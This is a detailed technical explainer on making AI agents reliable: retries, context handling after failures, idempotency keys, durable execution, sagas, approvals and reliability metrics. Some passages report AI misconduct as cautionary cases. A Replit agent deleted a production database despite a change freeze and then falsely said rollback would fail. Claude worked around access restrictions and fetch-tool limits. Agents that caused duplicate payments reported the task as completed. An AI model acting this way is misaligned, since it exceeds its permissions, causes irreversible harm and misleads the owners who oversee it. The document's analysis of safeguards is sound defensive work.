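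Suppose that 10% of order lookups fail, 2% because the order is missing from the database and 8% because of temporary faults. Three attempts then succeed 97.9% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise this above 98%. Suppose instead that all the faults are temporary, but half of them silently return the wrong order. The software accepts the wrong order and stops trying, so three attempts produce the right order only 94.7% of the time.

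### Timeouts, waiting times and circuit breakers

A timeout is the longest time the harness will wait for a reply. If it is too short, the harness abandons calls that would have worked, and retrying them adds load to a slow service. A timeout that is too long wastes the agent's time when a service is down.

Attempts in quick succession are rarely independent, because an overloaded database will probably still be overloaded a moment later. The harness therefore uses exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failure, for example 1, 2 and then 4 seconds. It should also randomise the waits, because if 500 agents lose their connection at the same moment and all wait exactly one second, the database receives 500 simultaneous calls.

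Retries need a limit because they add the most load when a service is least able to handle it. With up to three attempts and a failure rate of q, each request causes 1 + q + q² calls on average. That is 1.11 calls at a failure rate of 10%, and three when the service is down.

Attempts multiply when several layers of software retry independently. Suppose the database's client library tries every lookup three times, the harness runs a failed tool three times, and the model requests the lookup three times. If every call fails, one lookup produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. If the database is down and each call times out after ten seconds, the lookup takes four and a half minutes to fail, even without a wait between calls. Builders can avoid this by letting only one layer retry, or by giving all layers a shared limit.

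A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service. It might open after five failures in a row and reject every call immediately for 30 seconds. It then lets one trial call through and closes again if that call succeeds. The agent can detect the outage immediately, and the service has time to recover.

### Why an agent's second attempt is different

Repeating a lookup sends the same request to the same database, but an agent that repeats a whole task may start from a different state. Its context may still contain the failed attempt, which can lead it to make further mistakes (self-conditioning), and any files or records it changed may still be altered. Tasks that an agent has failed once also tend to be harder, so second attempts succeed less often on average than first attempts, even if nothing has changed.

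Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the effect of the context. A task has T steps. In the first attempt each step fails with probability ε₀, and in every later attempt with a higher probability ε₁, because the record of the failure contaminates the context. The chance of completing a first attempt is p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and the chance of completing a later one is p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts is then

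p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

Yang applies this to results the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The agent solved 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The model matches the observed 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%, and Yang concludes that contamination makes each step about seven times as likely to fail.

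Yang chose p₁ to produce the close match, so the match is no evidence for the model. Any result between 76.1% and 98.6% would have fitted equally well. The factor of seven also depends on an assumed eight steps per task, and with a single step it would be 3.7. The same two figures would also result without any contamination if the agent could never solve 19% of the problems and solved the rest 94% of the time. Yang quotes Verdent's description of "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which does not establish that the agent kept its context.

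Yang's own data on fresh restarts show similar gaps. USEagent solved 33.2% of problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with an expected 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to some problems being hard on every attempt. But the contamination formula would also fit USEagent's results if its success rate fell to 6.8% on each attempt after the first, even though those attempts started with no earlier context to contaminate them. Success rates alone therefore cannot show whether contamination occurred. The paper's advice to always clear the context before retrying rests on its assumption that contamination raises the error rate, so the advice needs a direct test.

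### Experiments on clearing the context

The strongest test is in *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where recent models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks with hidden traps that defeat the obvious approach. In one task, a transparent lid covers the box where the robot has to put some cubes. For tasks where the software reset the scene after a failure, the researchers compared agents that kept their history with fresh agents that had none. Within three attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86% of cases with its history and 62% without.

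They also varied what Claude Opus 5.5 could draw on after 57 failed first attempts:

| Record available to later attempts | Cases recovered within two more attempts |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the agent's own reasoning and commands | 36 of 57 |
| The robot's status messages, the pictures and the verdicts | 29 of 57 |
| The pictures only | 22 of 57 |
| Nothing (a clean restart) | 14 of 57 |

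The full record led to 22 more recoveries than a clean restart, and the record of events alone, without the agent's reasoning or commands, accounted for 15 of them. However, the tasks favour memory because a fresh agent is likely to fail in the same way. Memory should help less when the first attempt failed by chance.

Even agents with a full history often repeated their mistake. In a stacking task, 15 of 17 attempts that followed a collapse ended in another collapse. No agent removed the transparent lid in 36 attempts. Agents struggled mainly to find the cause of a failure. On a set of the harder traps, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43% of single retries when told only that it had failed, and in 93% when told why.

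Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that keeping a failed call in the context can make very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to repeat it. The models never chose that exact call as their most likely next action before it was in the context, but did so in 19% of cases afterwards. Most of the effect came from the text of the call itself, and the error message made little difference.

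Gumaan then let one of these models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work on 24 tasks with different records of its failures:

| What the context contained after a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the failure, without the call | 16% | 33% |
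| Nothing | 80% | 33% |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed call produced by far the most repetition. The model always wrote the most likely next token, so the same context led to the same call. Some randomness in its output would weaken this effect. Only the instruction clearly raised the success rate, though, and it did not clearly reduce repetition. The experiment used 24 tasks and one tiny model, so it is a poor guide to what larger agents would do.

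Other comparisons found smaller or uncertain effects. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) describes retries of 181 failed attempts to fix real Python bugs. Keeping a record of the failure raised the success rate by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the kind of record. The full history added 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.24). An interim analysis had shown a gain of 18.6 points, but there was no gain on the remaining 29 tasks.

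*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests agents that solve visual puzzles on a screen. The same failure recurred in 12 of 18 retries with the history cleared, 16 of 18 with it kept and 15 of 18 with a summary the agent had written. These differences are too small to show that any method works better. In all 24 summaries from an earlier round, the agents blamed the execution or missing observations and did not propose a different plan.

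These results do not support clearing the context as a general rule. A reasonable compromise is to start a fresh context with a short factual note of what the agent tried and what happened, and to require the agent to change something important. Xie and colleagues included both the note and the requirement in a set of instructions called LEAF-Lite, which raised GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%. The instructions also told the agent to test its assumptions and recheck finished steps, so the note may not account for most of the gain.

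### When to abandon an attempt

An agent that is still working may be unlikely to succeed, but a restart helps only if a new attempt would do better with the time and money that remain. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a failure alarm with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35. Suppose half of all attempts would fail if they continued. The alarm stops 90% of these, or 45% of all attempts, and wrongly stops 5% that would have succeeded. If a new attempt succeeds with probability r, the success rate changes by

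0.45r − 0.05(1 − r).

This is −5 points if new attempts always fail and +35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

Jain and Vedam also used recorded runs on seven programming problems to estimate the effect of restarting after every 16 model calls, within a total of 30. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting raised the estimated success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, it lowered the estimated rate from 68.6% to 26.3%.

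In a live experiment, an agent started a fresh conversation after three invalid tool calls in a row but kept its files. None of 20 attempts succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the restart, and the average cost rose by 57%. Wrong edits may have survived in the files.

### Matching the response to the fault

The harness can diagnose each fault and choose a response instead of always retrying. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, call such a harness a self-healing orchestrator. It monitors each step, classifies any fault, picks a recovery action within a fixed budget and checks the result. They tested it on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools. The table gives success rates for runs with at least one fault.

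| Fault | Main recovery actions | Retrying only | Self-healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Wait and retry, or use another tool | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | Use another tool, or plan around it | 64.4% | 75.3% |
| Changed data format | Repair the arguments of the call | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Malformed output | Ask for corrected output | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Incomplete response | Ask again, or use another tool | 59.0% | 89.7% |
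| Outdated information | Fetch it again or from another source | 73.1% | 100.0% |
| Contradictory evidence | Compare with an independent source | 85.7% | 100.0% |

Self-healing succeeded in 98.8% of all runs, including those without faults, compared with 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for replanning the whole task. The paper gives recovery rates of 27.6%, 24.0% and 21.0%, respectively, but these appear to be shares of all runs. Among runs that needed recovery, the rates are about 96%, 81% and 77%.

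Self-healing had the largest advantage over retrying when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, self-healing succeeded in 94.0% of runs and retrying in 85.3%. With five, the figures were 100.0% and 99.2%. Retrying did so well partly because the software drew new faults for each attempt, so a retry could clear even outdated information, which it could not do if the fault were permanent.

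The results for silent faults depend on an unusually good verifier, which used the tasks' own success criteria and so effectively had the correct answers. When tools returned plausible wrong values, the orchestrator gave no wrong answers with this verifier. Without it, the orchestrator gave a wrong answer in 17.6% of runs, slightly more than the 14.6% for simple retries.

The main benchmark also did not use a live model, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the recovery rules. In a small test with a live model, retrying, replanning and self-healing all completed every task. The study is good evidence that a suitable response to a correctly diagnosed fault reduces the number of attempts, but weak evidence of how much a real agent would gain.

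### Training agents to recover

Most agents learn to use tools from examples in which the tools work. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on more than 50,000 examples of tool failures followed by a suitable recovery, written with the help of GPT-5. When a tool fails during use, the system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery action recorded with it.

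With PALADIN, an agent using Gemma 3 12B recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75%. Without the lookup, the rate was 61.4%, so the training and the lookup both seem to matter. The strongest rival method, CRITIC, reached 76.34%. PALADIN averaged about 3.2 steps per task, compared with about 2.1 for the untrained model.

GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the agents may have learned to do well under GPT-5's simulation and grading rather than with real tools. The paper reports high recovery rates for kinds of error absent from the stored examples, but these rates match the main results after rounding for all four models, so it is doubtful that they are separate evidence. The models were also small, with about 8 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may need less of this training.

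### Substitutes and loops

A fallback tool helps only if it does not share the original's fault. If the order database and its backup each work 99% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.99% of the time. If both depend on the same network, the gain may be close to zero. A backup can also hide a fault, for example when the database is down and the agent reads last night's copy, which lacks the buyer's latest amendment. The harness should therefore give the agent the copy's date along with the order.

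A fallback model can keep an agent working when its usual model is unavailable, but it may respond differently to the same instructions or make more mistakes, so anyone relying on the result should know which model produced it. Disclosure became an issue in June 2026 in a case unrelated to outages. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had not told users that it was restricting some requests to its Fable 5 model about frontier AI development. After criticism, it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8.

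Agents also need protection from loops, in which they repeat a failing action until they run out of time or money. The harness can compare each new call with earlier ones, ignoring differences such as the order of the arguments, and stop or redirect the agent after a set number of repeats. In Gumaan's experiment, blocking exact repeats cut the share of runs that ended in a loop from 29% to 12%, but the agent solved no more tasks. A loop detector also needs exceptions for legitimate repetition, such as checking every minute whether a payment has cleared.

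### Handing over to a person

Eventually another attempt costs more than it is worth. Suppose a new attempt at processing an invoice costs 20 cents, and a clerk would charge $4 to handle it. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 5%. But if the attempt also has a 1% chance of making a wrong payment that goes unnoticed and costs $100 on average, its expected cost rises to $1.20, and its chance of success has to be above 30%.

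The limits should depend on what the tool does. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend more caution, and possibly human confirmation, for tools with irreversible effects, such as purchases. Their orchestrator hands over or stops when its budget runs out, unless it can safely return a partial result with a note of what is missing. For the invoice agent, a useful handover would include the scan, the order, the steps already tried and, above all, whether any payment may already have gone out. Otherwise the clerk would have to repeat the investigation and might pay the invoice again.

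An agent should also hand over to a person when the obstacle is a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and others in which it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. An agent trying to finish a task may treat "access denied" as one more fault to overcome. The harness can retry after a timeout but send a refusal of permission straight to a person. Blocking only the refused call is not enough, because the agent may look for another route to the same data.

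## Actions that cannot simply be repeated

Suppose an invoice agent asks a bank to send $4,800 to a furniture supplier, and the request times out. The request may never have reached the bank, the bank may have sent the money but its reply was lost, or the bank may still be processing the request and will send the money soon. The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, it pays the supplier twice in the second and third cases. If it gives up, the invoice may stay unpaid.

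### Delivery guarantees and idempotency keys

Under at-most-once delivery, the sender never repeats a request, so the receiver gets it once or not at all. Under at-least-once delivery, the sender repeats the request until a reply arrives, so the receiver may get it several times. When no reply arrives, the sender cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so no rule about when to resend can guarantee exactly one delivery.

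Repeated delivery does no harm if the action is idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but sending $4,800 is not. An idempotency key makes the payment idempotent as well:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique label for the payment and sends it with the request.
2. The bank stores the label together with the payment.
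3. If another request arrives with the same label, the bank does not pay again but returns the result of the first request.

This works only if the bank supports such keys and still stores them. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, tools store a key for 24 hours by default. A retry two days later would count as a new payment.

### Why checking first is not enough

An agent could instead look up whether the payment went through before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Timeouts and other faults hid what had happened to a request, and a program counted the actual effects. The table shows how often four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, caused a duplicate.

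| What happened to the request | Duplicates when few services accept keys | Duplicates when all services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply went missing | 9% | 4% |
| The service carried it out but returned a server error | 21% | 6% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| The service carried out half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

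Checking before resending a request works when only the reply is missing. In a larger comparison, the six strongest models duplicated just 0.5% of such requests. Checking fails when the original request is still in progress, because the agent finds nothing and sends a second one.

Li proves that better checking cannot let an agent both guarantee that a task gets done and always avoid duplicates. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when its original request never arrives. To do so, it must resend the request within those ten minutes. If the original is merely slow and takes effect after an hour, the agent sees the same things during the first ten minutes, so it also resends the request and causes a duplicate.

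Waiting is reliable only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking avoided both duplicates and omissions in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour avoided both in only 84% of runs, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average. With keys, agents avoided both in 92% of runs and took less than a minute.

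A lookup that can miss a pending request may be worse than having no lookup. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-idempotent requests when they could look up the result, but 13% when they could not. Without a lookup, they usually asked a person, who in this simulation always knew the answer. Agents that caused a duplicate reported the task as completed 90% of the time, so their reports would not have alerted the owner.

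### Where the key should come from

A conventional program normally retries by resending the stored request, but a model writes a new request each time. The invoice agent might label its first payment "Invoice 1093" and its second "Invoice #1093, chairs".

A key that depends on this text gives little protection. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval. The new label would produce a new key, and so would a retry that falls into the next interval. Two genuine payments with identical content in the same interval would share a key, and the supplier would receive only one of them. *Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from selected fields only, which solves the label problem if those fields include the invoice number and leave out the free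 text.

Letting the model manage the key is also risky. In Li's tests with keys and late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, 68% caused one. The agent changed the key in only two other cases, for example by adding "-retry1", and both led to duplicates.

The way a prompt describes keys can also affect which one a model uses. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the valid key every time. The test covered four software tasks with reasoning switched off, and the invalid key was deliberately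 included to mislead the models, so the results do not measure how often agents make this mistake in practice.

A safer design takes the decision away from the model. Before the first attempt, the harness records the intended payment for invoice 1093, including the amount and account, and creates one key for it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) similarly derives keys from a task identifier. If the model requests the payment again, the harness resends the recorded request with the original key and ignores the new wording.

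The record also helps when the model switches to another tool. If the bank transfer times out and the agent tries to pay by card, the card company can't use the bank's key to detect a duplicate payment. The harness should therefore block every payment for invoice 1093 until the transfer's outcome is confirmed.

### Durable execution

A crash creates a similar problem for the whole task. If the agent's computer restarts halfway through an invoice, the agent must neither lose its finished work nor repeat it. Durable execution solves this by recording each completed step so that the task can resume where it stopped. *LogAct* (2026) names Temporal and Restate as existing systems of this kind. For the invoice agent, it would work as follows:

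1. The model decides to pay, and the harness writes the decision to a log on disk.
2. The harness logs the payment request and its key, then sends the request.
3. The bank confirms the payment. The harness logs the confirmation, then shows it to the model.
4. The computer crashes before the agent has updated the ledger.
5. After the restart, the software runs the task again from the beginning. For every model or tool call in the log, it returns the recorded answer without making the call.
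6. At the first call without a recorded answer, the software starts making real calls again, and the agent updates the ledger.

The software must not query the model again for a decision already in the log, because the new response might differ. For example, the model might return a decision to hold the invoice for review after the payment has already gone out. *AgentRewind* (2026) applies this rule to agents by returning recorded model responses without contacting the model's provider.

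*LogAct* objects that such systems assume a programmer has fixed the possible sequences of steps and defined how to undo each step, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it works. Recording the model's choices largely solves the problem of unfixed sequences, since the replay follows whatever path the agent took, but it does not provide a way to undo steps. Replay also preserves mistakes. If the agent misread the total before the crash, it resumes with the same wrong total.

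### Effects outside the log

The log cannot guarantee that an external action happens exactly once. As *L3M* (2026) explains, performing an action and recording its result are two separate operations, and a crash can happen between them. If the computer crashes after a bank has sent a payment but before the harness has logged the confirmation, the log contains a request without a result, just as it would if the request had never left the computer.

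*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends marking such a call "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The mark can also appear on calls that never started, but a needless check does less harm than a second payment. The harness in that design passes each record to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so a power cut could still erase the latest entries. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) likewise forbids the software to assume that a call without a reply did not happen. The software may ask the service for a receipt, if the service offers one, and otherwise flags the task for attention.

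Restoring an earlier state can cause the same problem without a crash. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint, the agent pays the invoice, and then something goes wrong with the ledger. If the harness returns the agent to the checkpoint, the agent loses its record of a payment that has already gone through, so it may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties external effects to an agent's checkpoints. The harness can at least keep its list of intentions and keys outside the restored state.

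### Sagas

When a task fails after some of its actions have succeeded, the remaining option is to reverse them. A database can do this for its own data by holding back all changes until the whole transaction succeeds. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, observed that long transactions occupy the database's resources and delay shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. If the saga does not complete, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the partial work.

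For the invoice agent, the pairs might be:

| Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve $4,800 of the order's budget | Release the reservation |
| Pay the supplier | Request a refund |
| Post the payment to the ledger | Post a reversing entry |

If action j fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps j − 1 back to 1, in that order. If the ledger posting fails permanently, the agent requests the refund and then releases the budget. If it released the budget first, another agent could spend the $4,800 before it was refunded.

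Compensating for an action does not erase it. The other agents and the supplier may have seen the payment and acted on it, and the supplier may refuse the refund. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, advises making an irreversible action either the pivot of a saga, after which the saga only goes forward, or a later step that software can retry until it works. The invoice agent would complete every check that might fail, then pay, and then keep retrying the ledger posting.

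Timeouts also complicate compensation. If a payment times out and the agent immediately requests a refund, the bank may find nothing to refund and then complete the late payment. The agent must therefore confirm the outcome of an action before compensating for it. A refund can time out as well, so it needs its own idempotency key.

### Two ways to apply sagas to agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. The system stores what each agent has done, tracks which actions depend on others, and uses separate agents to check plans. It leaves much of the recovery to language models. According to a rival group that rebuilt the system, models write the plan's code, choose the compensating actions, and work out the inputs those actions need.

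The experiments in *SagaLLM* provide little evidence about compensation, because nothing was actually booked or cancelled. In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared the system with four language models on four scheduling problems. They mostly described individual plans and gave no success rates. In one problem, a traffic accident at 1:00 pm disrupted the trip to a wedding. DeepSeek R1 lost track of a completed action and had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. The paper states that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet it also describes the plan by OpenAI's o1 model as feasible.

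*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that relies more on ordinary code. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative. If neither works, RAC goes through the log in reverse, runs the compensating action for each completed call, and reports to the agent what it has undone. Developers can specify the compensating actions in the agent's settings or in the tools' descriptions. Otherwise RAC uses a model to find them, as in most of the experiments.

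Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a standard agent, with and without instructions on recovery. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded on problems with faults that the task description did not mention. The first figure in each cell is for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second for GPT-5.4.

| Problem | Standard agent | With instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
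| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the other two | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

RAC did best overall, but it solved the flight problem, the clearest test of undoing completed actions, in only two of six runs. On five easier planning problems, where the task description listed the possible faults, the standard agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash already succeeded in every run. Recovery software helped more on three sets of customer-service tasks, where the standard agent succeeded in 45% to 90% of runs and RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded in at least 97%.

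RAC often used far fewer tokens than SagaLLM. On the temporary breakdown, it used about 9,000 and SagaLLM used 71,000. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on the permanent breakdown, it replanned ten times, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and used five million tokens before failing. But on the flight problem, RAC used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so the comparison may not reflect how the original would perform.

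RAC has two limitations that matter for payments. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing, so it would skip a sent email without reporting it. It also undoes every completed action in a failed task. If an agent processed ten invoices as one task and the tenth failed, RAC would try to reverse the nine correct payments.

### Actions without an undo

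An agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email, even if it can send a correction afterwards. Agents do not seem to take more care with these actions. In Li's tests, after an unclear failure, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%. The higher rate for irreversible actions could be due to chance.

Protection therefore has to come before the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six ways for a control system to intervene. Before an action takes effect, the system can pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, or postpone it, but afterward it can only roll the action back.

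A preview shows what an action would do without doing it. The payment tool could return the payee, the account and the amount, and ordinary code could compare them with the purchase order. Staging delays the action so that people can still change it. The payment might wait in a batch that goes to the bank at five o'clock, and a message might wait ten minutes in an outbox. Approval holds the action until a person releases it.

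An approval should cover one exact action. In Zhang's system, permission to send sensitive data applies to specific content and a specific recipient, and expires once the agent has used it. If a clerk approves a payment of $4,800 and the model then writes $4,900, the harness should require a new approval. The clerk also needs to see the scan, because a misread total can look acceptable without it. A clerk who has approved hundreds of correct payments may stop reading them, which is a reason to require approval only for large or unusual ones.

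### Undoing one agent's work among several

Undoing an action becomes harder when other agents have since changed the same record. Suppose a purchase order has $10,000 left. One agent pays an invoice for $4,800, which leaves $5,200, and another pays one for $3,000, which leaves $2,200. If the first payment turns out to be wrong, restoring the balance to $10,000 would erase the second payment from the record. The compensating action should instead add $4,800 to the current balance, which gives the correct $7,000.

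Correcting the balance does not repair decisions that depended on the wrong one. If a third agent had rejected a $6,000 invoice while only $5,200 was left, returning the money would not reopen that invoice. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes recording which data each action used, so that the software can find and discard only what followed from the faulty change. A separate list would hold compensating actions for effects that the software cannot roll back. The paper reports no experiment testing this design.

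Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27, or about 6%, offer any form of rollback. This includes restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an external effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these even rarer. Many of the works deal only with storing and finding memories, so the 6% figure cannot be applied to agents in business use.

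### The deletion of a production database

Fortune (2025) reported that a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and removed data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data.

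The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. SaaStr explained on its own site that the agent had direct access to the production database, which holds a business's live data, while developing the software. The freeze evidently did not block the commands, so it seems to have depended on the agent following it.

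Staging would have helped most, because the same commands run on a separate development database would have destroyed only test data. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's documentation, agent sessions now connect to the development database. Approval would also have helped if the database had refused to run destructive commands without it.

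An idempotency key would have made no difference, because deleting the same records twice has the same effect as deleting them once. Durable execution would have recorded the deletion but not prevented it. A saga would have needed a backup to restore the records. Masad said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, according to the technology news site The Stack. He also told users that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget. Better documentation might have corrected the agent's false claim about the rollback, but an owner also needs a way to restore data without relying on the agent's advice.

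## Measuring reliability, in tests and in use

An owner who has added checks, retries and idempotency keys to an invoice agent still needs to know how often it fails and how much harm its failures do. The owner can estimate both from tests before the agent handles real invoices, and from records of its work afterwards.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

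| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether they use them in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
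| | Environment | Accuracy after harmless changes, such as a new date format |
| | Prompt | Accuracy after somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| | Discrimination | How often a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | How close the stated confidence was to the outcome |
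| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations were |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Safety is kept separate because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

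The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the customer-service test τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent ran every task five times. It also faced reworded instructions, altered data formats and injected faults. After finishing, it stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether it had broken any rules.

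### Three of the scores in numbers

If a fraction p of an agent's runs on a task succeed, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, this is 1 for zero or five successes, 0.36 for one or four, and 0.04 for two or three. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Agent A from the earlier example fails on every handwritten invoice and on nothing else, so it scores 1. Agent B, which has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice, would score (0.8)², or 0.64, over very many runs. With only five runs per task, its expected score is 0.71, because five runs sometimes agree by luck. An agent with a one-in-two chance of failing on any invoice would average 0.20 with five runs per task, but 0 over very many runs.

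The first version of the paper used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency. It gave zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. With that formula, Agent B would have scored 0.59. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is therefore not comparable with the current figures.

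Fault robustness is an agent's accuracy with injected faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent gets seven of ten invoices right. If it states 90% confidence every time, the average is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25, and its score is 0.75. If it always states 70%, it scores 0.79. If it states 95% for the seven right ones and 30% for the three wrong ones, it scores 0.97, and its owner would know from the low confidence which invoices to check.

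### Results by dimension

Outcome consistency remained modest. It ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders, and their costs varied considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. The results also depended on the test. GPT-5.5's consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

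Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changes of format. Rewording the instructions affected scores more, with robustness on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. The reworded instructions imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They had little effect on τ-bench, where the tools allow few ways to go wrong, but on GAIA an agent that reads a question slightly differently can start an entirely different web search.

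The high scores for faults are less reassuring than they look. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls but then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. According to the published pseudocode, a fault therefore reached the agent in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or 2.1% of calls. In a task with ten calls, the agent would see no fault at all about 81% of the time. Nine in ten of the faults were also loud, such as timeouts and server errors, and none was a plausible wrong value. The fault-injection studies described earlier, which exposed agents to such values directly, found much more trouble.

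Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The most accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA (79.2%) had the worst discrimination, at 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The paper is not quite consistent about τ-bench. According to its main text, discrimination has generally improved there, but according to a chart caption, most models' confidence carries no information about correctness.

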